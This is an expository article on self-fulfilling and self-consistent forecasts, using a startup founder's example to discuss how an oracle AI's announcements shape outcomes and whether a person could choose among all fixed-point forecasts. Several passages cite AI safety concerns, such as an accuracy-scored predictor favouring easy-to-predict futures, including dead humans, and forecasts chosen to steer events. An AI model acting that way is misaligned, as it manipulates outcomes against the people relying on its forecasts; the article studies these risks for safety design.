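# Computing every self-consistent forecast so that a person can choose among them

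## What a self-consistent forecast is and why a person might choose among several

A self-consistent forecast is one that is still correct after people have read it and reacted to it. Many forecasts, such as a forecast of rain, don't affect what they predict, so if they are correct, they are also self-consistent. But a prediction that a bank will fail can lead depositors to withdraw their money, which helps cause the failure. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which can change them. They then asked, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) describe in *Performative Prediction*, when a public prediction can change events and still come true.

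One proposed way to make a powerful AI system safer is to build it as an oracle, a system that only answers questions. But people act on an oracle's answers, so its forecasts can change the events they describe. Often there are several forecasts that would each come true if the oracle announced it. One response is to have the oracle compute all of them and let a person choose. Whether that can work is largely a mathematical question, and answering it requires defining a few terms.

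### Forecasts and response maps

A forecast here is a probability for one event, or for each of several possible outcomes, and somebody will read it. The response map f takes each forecast p to the probability f(p) that the event would have if p were announced. Suppose a city announces every morning how likely its ring road is to jam. If it announced 0, everybody would drive and the road would jam with probability 0.8. Each extra ten percentage points of announced risk would keep enough drivers at home to cut the real risk by six points. The response map is then f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p.

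If the city announces 0.8, the real probability falls to 0.32. The difference f(p) − p, here −0.48, is the displacement, which measures how wrong the forecast becomes once drivers have heard it. A self-consistent forecast has zero displacement, so f(p) = p. Mathematicians call such a p a fixed point of f. For the ring road, the equation 0.8 − 0.6p = p has one solution, p = 0.5, so if the city announces 0.5, drivers respond in a way that makes the real probability 0.5.

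Suppose the city corrects itself by announcing whatever its last forecast would have brought about. Starting from 0.8, it would announce 0.32, then 0.61, then 0.44, then 0.54, getting closer to 0.5 each time. A self-consistent forecast is stable if this procedure leads back to it from nearby, and unstable if the procedure leads away. A rumour of a petrol shortage that sends drivers to the pumps can produce an unstable one. Suppose f(p) = 1.5p − 0.2 in the middle of the scale, so that 0.4 is self-consistent. A city that starts at 0.42 would announce 0.43, then 0.445, then 0.47, moving further from 0.4 each time. Each round of correction multiplies a small distance from the self-consistent forecast by roughly the slope of f there, so the forecast is stable if the slope is between −1 and 1, and unstable if it is above 1 or below −1.

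The same definitions cover questions with more than two answers. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, take p to be a probability distribution over a fixed list of outcomes. The set of all such distributions is the simplex, and f maps the simplex to itself. They treat self-consistency as a standard of honesty because, if f(p) can lie far from p, a reader who sees p learns almost nothing about what will happen. A reader can plan around a forecast with small displacement.

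### The founder example

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, tells a story that is useful throughout this subject. A founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and the number affects how much money arrives and how hard everyone works. Heitzig gives the response map a definite formula:

f(p) = p + (p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(αp + β), with α = −25/12 and β = −25/36.

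Everything after the first p is the displacement. It is a product of four factors, so it is zero exactly when one of them is. The first three are zero at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. The last is zero at −1/3, which is not a probability, and is negative for every p from 0 to 1. The founder's question therefore has three self-consistent answers. Any other forecast differs from the chance the founder has after hearing it. At p = 0.5, for example, the first three factors are 0.4, −0.3 and −0.4, which multiply to 0.048. The last factor is about −1.74, so the displacement is about −0.083, and a founder who hears "fifty-fifty" has a chance of 0.417.

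| Announced p | Resulting f(p) | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | +0.050 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.153 | −0.047 |
| 0.4 | 0.308 | −0.092 |
| 0.6 | 0.542 | −0.058 |
| 0.8 | 0.800 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.855 | +0.005 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.950 | −0.050 |

On a square graph with the announced probability along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side, a forecast is self-consistent where the curve of f meets the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. Heitzig's curve starts at a height of 0.05 on the left edge, a little above the diagonal, and rises the whole way across. It crosses below the diagonal at 0.1 and runs well below it through the middle, with the widest gap near 0.4. It crosses back above at 0.8, stays above by less than half a percentage point, and crosses below again at 0.9. It ends at 0.95 on the right edge.

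The slope is about 0.49 at 0.1, 1.17 at 0.8 and 0.79 at 0.9, so 0.1 and 0.9 are stable and 0.8 is unstable. An oracle that started at 0.4 and kept correcting itself would pass through 0.31, 0.23, 0.17 and 0.14 on its way to 0.1. From 0.79 it would also fall to 0.1, though slowly at first, while from 0.81 it would rise slowly to 0.9. The unstable forecast separates the starting points that lead to 0.1 from those that lead to 0.9.

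The forecast of 0.8 is true even though it is unstable. If the oracle announces 0.8 once and stops, the startup succeeds with probability 0.8. If it announced 0.79 instead, the forecast would be off by less than 0.2 percentage points. The instability matters only when somebody revises the forecast in light of its effects, because each revision then moves it further from 0.8.

Oesterheld and colleagues describe a very similar case, in which a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run and the self-consistent probabilities are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The middle one is again unstable. One should expect this when a confident forecast partly fulfils itself in both directions, because a curve that crosses the diagonal downwards twice must cross it upwards in between.

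### Why picking one is a decision

Suppose the oracle knows the founder's response map exactly and has to announce one number. An honest oracle can't announce 0.4, because her chances would then be 0.31, but it can announce 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, each of which would be correct once announced. Heitzig argues that by picking one of these, the oracle decides what the founder's chances will be, and that her question gave it no grounds for choosing.

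Measures of accuracy can fail to single out one self-consistent forecast. The usual measures are proper scoring rules, which give forecasters their best expected score for reporting what they believe, as long as the report has no effect on the event. A standard one is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. For a self-consistent forecast p, the expected penalty is p(1 − p). If the self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the middle one has the worst expected penalty, 0.16, while the forecasts of probable failure and probable success tie at 0.09.

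In the founder's example, an oracle that simply minimised the expected penalty would choose a forecast that is not self-consistent. If it announces 0, the startup still has a 0.05 chance, and if it announces 1, the chance is 0.95. Either forecast is off by five percentage points and has an expected penalty of 0.05, which is lower than that of any self-consistent forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule (one where only the true belief earns the best score), there are response maps whose only self-consistent forecast scores worse than some other forecast. They also show that under fairly mild conditions the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0.

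Hudson and Treutlein (2023), in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, use the stock market as an example. If a trusted oracle predicts that prices will rise, people buy and prices rise; if it predicts a fall, people sell and prices fall, so either prediction would come true. We would like the oracle to choose the prediction that is better for humanity, but then somebody has to specify what "better" means and get the oracle to pursue it. That is the problem of aligning an AI agent with human values, which the builders had hoped to avoid by making an oracle. Hudson and Treutlein also consider an oracle that reports its honest estimates and optimises nothing. If "80% A, 20% B" and "30% A, 70% B" would each be accurate if reported, the oracle has no preference between them, and some other tiebreaker must settle the answer. That tiebreaker could be something nobody chose on purpose, such as which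 solution the search reaches first.

No simple rule such as "announce the highest probability" works in every case, even though it seems right for the founder. For a bank run, the highest probability is the worst one, and for a share price, the better answer depends on whether one is buying or selling. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) points out that if we could say which outcomes were desirable, we could reward predictions that bring them about, but we would then have built an agent rather than a predictor. However, a predictor scored only on accuracy has an incentive to favour whichever future is easiest to predict, and the paper notes that dead humans are easier to predict than live ones.

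Hubinger and colleagues doubt that readers' reactions are enough to keep self-consistent forecasts tolerable. They accept that there is some pressure in that direction, since a forecast of disaster should make people change course, and then it would not come true. But this pressure favours futures that look good to the people reading the forecast, who may judge the distant future badly. It can also fail even when everybody sees the harm coming. For example, shareholders as a group would prefer the share price to rise, but each of them who reads that it will fall does best to sell.

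Another way out is to ask instead how likely success would be if nobody read the answer. This question normally has a single answer, and Hudson and Treutlein would most like to have an oracle that ignores its own influence. Heitzig objects that once the founder has read the answer, it is no longer true that nobody read it. The startup example shows the size of the problem, since Heitzig sets the chance of success at 0.4 if the oracle gives no answer, and we have already seen what happens to a founder who hears 0.4.

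### Leaving the choice to a person

If choosing among self-consistent forecasts is a decision about the world, there is a case for giving that choice to someone entitled to make such decisions. Under this proposal, the oracle computes the self-consistent forecasts and a person selects which one to announce. For example, the founder would see 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 and could pick 0.9. Her investors would then read a true forecast, and the preference for success over failure would be hers, so nobody would need to train it into the oracle.

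The proposal requires the oracle to list every self-consistent forecast. If it could leave out 0.9, it would already have made most of the decision, and the person could choose only among the forecasts that remained. The rest of the subject is therefore about finding every solution, which is a much stronger requirement than finding one.

Nobody appears to have developed this proposal in print, although a short search could easily miss an informal version. Several existing ideas are similar. Hudson and Treutlein mention that it may be possible to train a model to select self-consistent forecasts with desirable properties, in which case the selection happens inside the model. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using an oracle only where there is a unique self-consistent forecast and it is desirable. In the Scientist AI design described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*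 (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the selection happens outside the predictor and, by Heitzig's account, follows criteria that people write down beforehand and can audit. Heitzig's own proposal is the most similar. One version starts from all the self-consistent values but uses a fixed rule to build a single set-valued answer from them, which leaves no choice for a person to make.

Forecasts can also be used deliberately to select an outcome. *Coordinating users of shared facilities via data-driven predictive assistants and game theory* (2018) describes a digital assistant that forecasts only the total use of a facility, and proves that some policy for making these forecasts is self-fulfilling. Announcing such a forecast can steer users into one of several equilibria, meaning patterns of behaviour in which nobody gains by acting differently alone. The founder would likewise be selecting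 one of several outcomes when she chose a forecast, and she would know it.

Even a complete list of self-consistent forecasts can leave out a forecast that would lead to a better outcome. The highest chance of success in the example is 0.95, and it comes from announcing 1, which is false. By restricting herself to forecasts that come true, she gives up five percentage points. The loss can be much larger. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024) studies groups whose members succeed only if enough of their neighbours cooperate. Whenever success takes more than one cooperator, "everyone will defect" is a self-fulfilling prediction. In one of the paper's small networks it is the only one, so a person given the full list would have only that bad forecast to choose. A different prediction would lead every member to success, but it would not come true.

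It therefore matters whether a response map has any self-consistent forecasts, and how many. The founder's three are easy to find because Heitzig wrote the formula around them. A real system would have to search using only an estimate of f, and it is not obvious that it could find every solution or know when it had. Showing several forecasts raises another difficulty, because the response map gives the founder's chances only after a single number is announced. If she and her investors see 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 side by side, they learn that her prospects depend on which number everyone believes, which they could not have learned from any one of the forecasts alone. The response map does not determine whether 0.9 would still come true once they know this.

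## Estimating how the outcome responds to each forecast

A real oracle would have to estimate the response map f from evidence about how people react to forecasts, and any error in that estimate carries through to the list of self-consistent forecasts.

### What the response map has to describe

"Success" needs a checkable definition, such as still trading after five years, and a different definition gives a different f. For example, an enthusiastic forecast might keep a startup alive for a year on investors' money without making it more likely to make a profit. The date when the outcome is measured also matters because people take time to react. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that the standard theory assumes people have finished reacting, without specifying how long that takes. Traffic settles within hours of a new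 route recommendation, but loan applicants may need years to work out how a bank's model treats them.

The next choice is who reads the forecast. If only the founder reads it, it can change how hard she works. If investors read it too, it can also change her funding. The effect also depends on how many other founders receive forecasts. Investors who read 0.9 about one startup can move their money there, but if they read 0.9 about every startup in the city, they can't fund them all. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) notes that, in general, changing one person's prediction can have a different effect from changing everybody's. A small trial may therefore give the wrong f for an oracle in general use.

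The precision of the forecast determines how many values of f must be estimated. With two outcomes, a forecast in whole percentages can take 101 values, so f is a table with 101 rows. The predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose gives its answers to a fixed number of binary digits, which also makes the table finite. In whole percentages, the table grows to 5,151 rows for three outcomes and about 97 million for six. Nobody could try that many forecasts, so estimating f then requires assuming that similar forecasts have similar effects.

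Finally, whether f slopes up or down depends on what the hospital does with the forecast. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two kinds of hospital model. One predicts which patients will soon be readmitted, and a high score prompts follow-up care that can keep them out of hospital. The other predicts which patients will die, and a high score can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. So a higher forecast lowers the risk of readmission but raises the risk of death.

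### Why the announcement is an intervention

f(p) is the chance of success if the oracle announces p, whatever its reasons for doing so. This is different from the success rate among startups for which the oracle has announced p. Suppose an oracle's forecasts affect nobody but are well calibrated, so that 30% of the startups it rates at 0.3 succeed, and so on for every other number. Someone who treated its announcements as evidence would conclude that f(p) = p everywhere, and that every forecast is self-consistent. In fact each startup has a flat response map and exactly one self-consistent forecast. An announcement of 0.9 was a good sign only because the oracle had good reasons for it, such as a strong team, and announcing 0.9 to a weak team won't make it strong.

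Causal models express the difference with the notation do(·). The probability of success given do(announce 0.9) is the probability of success if somebody sets the announcement to 0.9 from outside and leaves everything before it unchanged. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) defines a forecast F as correct if it equals the distribution of outcomes under do(F).

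Bengio and colleagues include the same idea in their Requirement 3.28. Their predictor must learn to predict what would happen if the system released a given prediction, treating the release as an intervention. The intervention may change the predictor's estimates about the future but not about the past, so supposing "we announce 0.9" can't raise its estimate of how good the founder's team already is. They suggest teaching this partly by including toy cases in the training data where a prediction affects its own outcome.

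The requirement also forbids any training signal from passing back through a released prediction, so the predictor is never scored on what its own forecasts cause. Otherwise, training could reward it for forecasts that cause convenient results. If people record what followed a forecast, they can use that record only in the dataset for a later training run, where it can improve the estimate of f.

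Heitzig notes that the distinction between evidence and intervention matters only when the predictor models the process that generates its own reports. If a separate search procedure gives it hypothetical reports one at a time, treating a report as evidence is equivalent to treating it as an intervention. This helps when the oracle uses its estimate of f, but not when it learns that estimate from past forecasts, because the forecasters had reasons for the numbers they announced.

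### Only the announced forecast gets an outcome

The founder hears one number, and then her startup succeeds or fails. Nobody sees what would have happened if she had heard a different number. Even for the number she did hear, a single outcome is very little evidence about the probability of success. Heitzig leaves open how to estimate f for reports that the oracle never makes.

The obvious remedy is to pool many similar cases, but Kehrenberg and colleagues warn that data from real deployments would cover only the models that somebody tried, and that collecting them could be very expensive or even unethical. They know of no real-world dataset of this kind. Researchers usually take an ordinary dataset and add a reaction of their own design, so we have little evidence about how well these methods recover real reactions.

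Pooling can also fail however much data there is. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, one can't recover the effect of forecasts from data in which people with the same features always get the same forecast. Suppose an oracle scored each startup's quality from 0 to 1, announced the score as the startup's chance of success, and turned out to be well calibrated. Quality alone might determine success, or quality might be irrelevant and investors might have made each forecast come true. The data fit both explanations perfectly, because the forecast always equaled the quality score. But for a startup of quality 0.6, the only self-consistent forecast under the first explanation is 0.6, while every forecast is self-consistent under the second.

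The same paper tests several solutions to this problem, using census income data and a simulated reaction. The researchers trained a model on people's features, the forecasts they had received and their outcomes, then tested it under a very different forecaster. When the original forecaster was a simple deterministic formula, the model attributed the outcomes entirely to the forecasts and did worse than a model that ignored them. Adding random noise to the forecasts fixed this, because similar people then received different forecasts. Using a forecaster more complex than the true relationship between features and outcomes also worked, as did rounding the forecasts so that nearly identical people sometimes fell on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. These last two fixes assume that a forecast has the same effect on everyone who receives it. Without that assumption, rounding reveals the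 effect only near the boundaries. All of these methods require a record of the forecasts people received.

Adding random noise to the forecasts is the most dependable fix, but finding every self-consistent forecast would require noise that covers the whole scale. If the founder's usual forecast is 0.1 and the noise never exceeds five percentage points, the data can't show how the outcome responds to a forecast of 0.9. Some kinds of noise have no upper limit, but they rarely produce changes that large. With Laplace noise (a standard choice for protecting privacy) averaging five points in size, a forecast of 0.1 would come out as 0.8 or more about once in 2.4 million announcements.

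Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also found, with 5,000 training examples, that errors grew as the new forecasts moved further from the old ones. They recommend moving gradually away from forecasts already in use. This is sensible advice for improving a forecaster, but someone who wants a complete list of self-consistent forecasts also needs to know how the outcome responds to forecasts far from those in use. Testing this directly would mean giving some founders forecasts that the oracle believed to be false, and the founders might act on them.

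Other methods give less information about f. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, test whether predictions affect outcomes by giving different predictions to different groups and comparing the results. They derive how many trials this takes and find cases where too few are available to tell. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) measures responsiveness by the share of people who changed their behaviour because of a prediction, such as drivers who took another route. These methods could suggest that f is nearly flat, in which case a person probably has little choice among self-consistent forecasts. They wouldn't show that a curve like the founder's crosses the diagonal three times.

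The estimate for a forecast that nobody has tried depends on the kind of curve one assumes. Kehrenberg and colleagues distinguish the error that comes from having too little data from the error that comes from assuming a family of curves that doesn't include the true one. The assumed family can also limit the number of solutions. A straight line crosses the diagonal at most once, unless it is the diagonal, and a quadratic crosses it at most twice. Someone who fitted either to the founder's case would miss at least one of her three self-consistent forecasts, however much data they had.

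Bengio and colleagues instead assume that every future event follows a causal mechanism that has also operated in the past. Even if investors have never read a forecast of "0.9" about this startup, they have read good news about others. The approach depends on people reacting to an oracle much as they reacted to the sources of that earlier news.

### Readers who react to being predicted

People may treat an AI's predictions differently from other information. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four online studies with 1,305 people, based on a philosophical puzzle called Newcomb's problem. In the basic task, participants could take either box B alone or both box B and box A, which always held $1. They were told that an AI had already predicted their choice. Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted they would take only that box, and nothing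 if it had predicted they would take both. Since the contents were already fixed, taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking box B alone.

In the first study, 41% of participants who were told that an AI had predicted their choice gave up the dollar and took only box B, compared with 26% of those told that a random wheel had filled the box. In a larger second study, the figures were 42–45% with an AI and 15% with a random generator. Across the two studies, the supposed AI multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39. The studies involved no real prediction, and participants heard nothing about the AI's accuracy. Naito and Shirado think that many participants treated their own choice as a sign of what the AI had predicted, so they acted to match the prediction they hoped for.

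The third study used stories about everyday decisions, such as whether to attend another job interview. Participants made the equivalent choice in 27% of cases when an AI had predicted their behaviour, 37% when a human expert had, and 11% when nobody had. A response map estimated from human forecasters may therefore be wrong for an AI, even if the AI gives the same forecast.

In the fourth study, people played five rounds and saw the results, while the AI made the same prediction every time. Its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, which Naito and Shirado compare to a self-fulfilling prophecy. But the increase came from the group for whom the AI always predicted "both boxes". Box B was always empty for them, so they may simply have learned to take the dollar. In the last round, 31% of them still took only box B, twice the rate with a random generator.

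These studies suggest that people can react to a forecast they haven't read. If so, a founder who knows that an unread forecast exists may behave differently from one who has never heard of the oracle, which makes "no forecast" harder to define. The studies don't provide any points on a response map, since nobody saw a probability before choosing.

### How errors move solutions and delete them

Suppose the estimated response map is f(p) + e, where e is a small error, and let p be a true self-consistent forecast at which f has slope s. The estimated solution lies at some nearby point p + d, which satisfies

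f(p + d) + e = p + d.

Over a short distance f is nearly straight, so f(p + d) is about p + sd. Substituting this gives sd + e = d, and therefore

d = e / (1 − s).

So the solution moves by the size of the error divided by the absolute value of 1 − s. If the curve crosses the diagonal at a shallow angle, s is close to 1 and a small error moves the solution a long way. In the founder example, the solution at 0.1 moves by about twice the error, the one at 0.8 by about six times and the one at 0.9 by about five times. The table shows what happens if the estimate is too low by 0.004 everywhere.

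| True solution | Slope of f | Movement per unit of error | Estimated solution by the formula | Exact estimated solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| 0.8 | 1.17 | 6.1 | 0.824 | 0.834 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 4.9 | 0.881 | 0.871 |

The formula works well at 0.1 but understates how far the solutions at 0.8 and 0.9 move toward each other. Between 0.8 and 0.9 the true displacement is positive but peaks at only 0.0046, near p = 0.853. If the estimate is too low by 0.005, the estimated displacement is negative throughout that range, so the estimated curve never rises back above the diagonal and both upper solutions disappear.

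The founder's list would then contain a single forecast, about 0.09. If the oracle announced it, her real chance would be 0.095, so the forecast would look accurate to anyone who checked it later, and no one could tell from the oracle's track record that 0.9 had also been available. To rule out this mistake directly, the oracle would have to announce 0.853 to about 23,000 startups just like hers, the number needed to distinguish a displacement of 0.0046 from zero by two standard errors.

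An upward error in the estimate removes solutions only if it exceeds 0.092, because the displacement falls to −0.092 between the solutions at 0.1 and 0.8. An error larger than that removes both of them. This threshold is about twenty times the downward error that removes the solutions at 0.8 and 0.9.

Errors can also add solutions. Suppose the true map were the lowered one, with only the bleak solution, and the oracle's estimate were 0.005 too high. The oracle would then list 0.8 and 0.9 as well. A founder who chose 0.9 would have a real chance of 0.895, so the mistake would do her little harm. If the estimate is never wrong by more than e, every forecast on the list has a true displacement of at most e. Small errors in f therefore barely affect the accuracy of the listed forecasts, but they can remove the one the founder would have chosen. An oracle can guard against this by also listing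 forecasts whose estimated displacement is small but not zero, though somebody then has to set the tolerance.

### When the forecast stops affecting the target

A forecaster can sometimes avoid estimating f by predicting the outcome under each possible action. Boeken and colleagues give a simplified example about Covid-19. If the forecast probability of many cases is above one half, the government imposes social distancing and there are few cases. Otherwise it does nothing and there are many. No single probability is correct, because each one leads to the opposite result. But the forecaster can say that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it, which remains true however the government reacts. Boeken and colleagues call such a target forecast-invariant because, once we specify the action, the probability of the outcome no longer depends on the forecast. Climate scientists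 do something similar when they predict temperatures for several pollution scenarios.

This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the stated action, and if no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. The second condition fails if, for example, the founder's investors know something about her product that the oracle doesn't. If they invest after reading a gloomy forecast, they probably know something good, so her chance given that they invest depends on which forecast they read. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only which variables can influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the action separates the forecast from the outcome in this way.

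A forecast-invariant target has exactly one correct forecast for each action, so the founder would be choosing between actions instead of forecasts. The oracle still has to estimate what would follow from actions that nobody takes. In the Covid example, the government chooses distancing, so nobody ever tests the forecast of many cases without it. The forecaster can also have an incentive to be inaccurate, because a conditional forecast influences which action people take, and Boeken and colleagues show that the usual scoring rules can then reward an incorrect forecast.

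The oracle could give the founder a separate chance of success for each amount of investment, which would account for the forecast's effect on her funding. But in Heitzig's story the forecast also changes how hard everyone works, and effort is difficult to specify in advance or check afterwards. Unless the oracle can specify effort too, each amount of investment has its own response map, probably flatter than the original, and somebody still has to estimate it.

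## Checking that a self-consistent forecast exists

If an oracle finds no self-consistent forecast, either its search missed one or none exists. To tell which, we need to know whether one must exist. When forecasts are probabilities, this depends almost entirely on whether small changes in the forecast produce only small changes in the outcome.

### An audience that does the opposite

Suppose the city can announce only "jam" or "no jam", and all its drivers react the same way. If it announces a jam, everybody stays home and the road is clear. If it announces no jam, everybody drives and the road jams. Either announcement would be false, so no self-consistent forecast exists.

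*Fixed points and free will* describes the general case, in which somebody tells an agent what it will do and the agent takes that into account when it acts. If the agent has at least two possible actions, it can always do something other than what it was told, and then no announcement is self-consistent. Less stubborn audiences can cause the same problem. With two possible announcements there are four possible response maps, one of which has no self-consistent announcement. With ten announcements, 35% of response maps have none, and the share approaches 37% as the number of announcements grows.

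The city can also announce a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose drivers differ in how much risk they will tolerate, so that traffic thins gradually as the announced risk rises, and f(p) = 1 − p. Announcing 0 still guarantees a jam and announcing 1 still guarantees a clear road, but if the city announces 0.5, the road jams with probability 0.5.

### One event

For a single event, a self-consistent forecast exists if f is continuous, meaning that we can keep the change in f(p) as small as we like by changing p little enough. The proof uses the displacement, f(p) − p. At p = 0 the displacement is f(0), which is a probability and so can't be negative. At p = 1 it is f(1) − 1, which can't be positive. The displacement is continuous because f is, and by the intermediate value theorem a continuous function can't change sign without passing through zero. So the displacement is zero for some p from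 0 to 1, and that p is a self-consistent forecast.

In the founder example, the displacement is +0.05 at 0 and −0.05 at 1. The proof doesn't depend on these values, because the signs at the two ends follow from probabilities lying between 0 and 1. An oracle that knows only that the founder's response map is continuous can therefore conclude that at least one self-consistent forecast exists.

### Several outcomes

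With three or more outcomes, the displacement is a list of numbers, one for each outcome, so it has no single sign to follow. We instead need a theorem that L. E. J. Brouwer proved around 1910: if a set in ordinary finite-dimensional space is non-empty, closed, bounded and convex, every continuous function from the set to itself has a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues apply it directly to forecasts, taking the simplex as the set. The conditions are easy to check, and a simple example shows why each is needed.

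| Condition | Why the simplex meets it | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Closed (includes its own edges) | Forecasts may use the probabilities 0 and 1 | If the oracle may never say exactly 0 or 1, f(p) = p/2 has no solution |
| Bounded | No probability exceeds 1 | If sellers always charge one pound more than the forecast price, no price forecast is right |
| Convex (has no gaps or holes) | Any average of two forecasts is also a forecast | If the city refuses to say anything between 0.4 and 0.6, f(p) = 1 − p has no solution |
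| f maps the set to itself | Whatever the oracle announces, the outcomes have some probability distribution | A rule could send every forecast outside the set |
| f is continuous | It may not be, since this depends on the audience | The curve can jump over the diagonal |

The simplex is obviously non-empty, so continuity is the only condition that requires us to know anything about readers.

Suppose the city forecasts which of three roads will be slowest. Drivers who hear "north" crowd onto the east road, those who hear "east" crowd onto the west road, and those who hear "west" crowd onto the north road, so any forecast that names one road with certainty will be wrong. Suppose the city instead announces a probability for each road, and the east road's chance of being slowest equals the probability announced for north, the west road's equals that for east, and the north road's equals that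 for west. Then a forecast of one third for each road is correct. If the city had to rule out at least one road, the allowed forecasts would form only the outline of a triangle, and the one-third forecast would lie in the hole in the middle.

Brouwer's theorem guarantees a solution without saying where it is, and finding it can be expensive.

### The dispute over public prediction

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it wrong, as Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. The worry was that a forecaster who adjusted for people's reaction would have to keep adjusting forever, because people would react to each new forecast too.

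In 1954 two papers used Brouwer's theorem to answer this worry. Grunberg and Modigliani considered a commodity market in which the published forecast affects the price that suppliers expect, which in turn affects the actual price. They concluded that a correct public forecast exists whenever a correct private one does, provided the variables are bounded and the relations between them are continuous (quoted in Rochberg 1967, *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*). These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and they thought the real world normally met them.

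The other paper, by Herbert Simon, was about election polls. Suppose 54% of voters intend to vote for a candidate, but the candidate loses half a percentage point for each point by which the published forecast exceeds 50%, because supporters relax or voters side with the underdog. A forecast of 54% would then produce a vote of 52%, while a forecast of 52⅔% would be correct. A review of the evidence that Rochberg summarises found no support for large net effects of polls on results, though small ones were possible. If the effects are small, the correct public forecast is close to the one that would be correct if kept private.

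Neither result requires the forecaster to keep adjusting the forecast until it settles. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), Grunberg and Modigliani corrected the philosopher Roger Buck, who had read them as saying that a correct forecast is possible if the successive adjustments converge. The difference matters when people overreact to a forecast, because the adjustments may never converge even though a correct forecast exists. Suppose f(p) = 1.1 − 1.2p, with values limited to between 0 and 1. A city that starts at 0.6 and keeps correcting itself would announce 0.38, 0.64, 0.33 and 0.71, and would eventually alternate between 0 and 1 for ever. If it had started by announcing 0.5, that forecast would have been correct.

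A correct forecast can exist without anybody knowing it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole model of the market, including how much suppliers will believe the forecast, and that each level of belief has a different correct forecast. In the ring road example, with f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p, the correct forecast is 0.5. If only half the drivers believe the city and the rest drive as though it had announced 0, the map becomes 0.8 − 0.3p and the correct forecast rises to about 0.62.

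Palacio-Vera also questions whether a correct public forecast always requires a correct private one. His model contains "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do (as in traffic jams), and "trackers", who do the same (as in bank runs). When everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even where a correct private one isn't, because the announcement creates the expectation that people act on. The main obstacle is then the forecaster's credibility.

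Later economists disagreed about how often the guarantee holds. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) studies a model of a whole economy under uncertainty and finds that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it is based on a very narrow class of data. *Predictability and Reflexivity* (Grunberg, 1986) maintains that at least one correct public prediction exists for most self-defeating predictions of social events.

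The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert criticized Simon's use of Brouwer's theorem in 1982, objecting that Simon had no right to use continuous variables and that mathematics alone can't establish facts about society. He also called the proof redundant because experience had already shown that published election forecasts can come true. A companion article, *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982), argued that the real burden of Simon's proof was sociological rather than mathematical. Simon replied in the same issue of the journal *Inquiry* and returned to the subject in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997). The physicist John Barrow repeated the objection about continuous variables in a 1998 letter to *The Times Higher Education Supplement*, writing that the theorem can't be applied to discrete systems such as choices.

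The objection about continuous variables is correct but matters little for a large electorate. Suppose a pollster announces a whole number of votes, and changing the announcement by one vote never changes the result by more than 100 votes. The lowest possible announcement can't be too high and the highest can't be too low, so there must be two neighbouring announcements where the lower is not too high and the higher is not too low. Their errors add up to at most 101 votes, so one of them is wrong by no more than 50 votes. In an election with ten million voters, that is an error of 0.0005%.

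But this argument assumes that no small change in the announcement sways many voters at once. The critics are right about this assumption, because it is a claim about people and no theorem can prove it. It is plausible for a crowd whose members each respond at a different threshold, but much less plausible for a single reader or an institution that follows a rule.

### When the response jumps

In the earlier Covid-19 example, a forecast of many cases leads to social distancing, which makes the forecast wrong. Suppose a law requires distancing whenever the forecast is at least 0.5, and an outbreak happens if and only if there is no distancing. Then f(p) = 1 for every p below 0.5, and f(p) = 0 for every p from 0.5 up. Every forecast below 0.5 is too low by more than 0.5, and every forecast from 0.5 up is too high by at least 0.5. Any response map's curve starts above the diagonal and ends below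 it, unless it touches the diagonal at one of the ends. This curve jumps from above the diagonal to below it without touching it.

Thresholds like this are common. Perdomo mentions schools where counselors give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed cut-off. Suppose students have a 0.5 chance of graduating without help and a 0.75 chance with it, and counselors help everyone whose forecast is below 0.6. A forecast below 0.6 then leads to a 0.75 chance, and a forecast of 0.6 or more leads to a 0.5 chance. So no forecast matches the chance it leads to, and the closest, 0.6, is off by 0.1.

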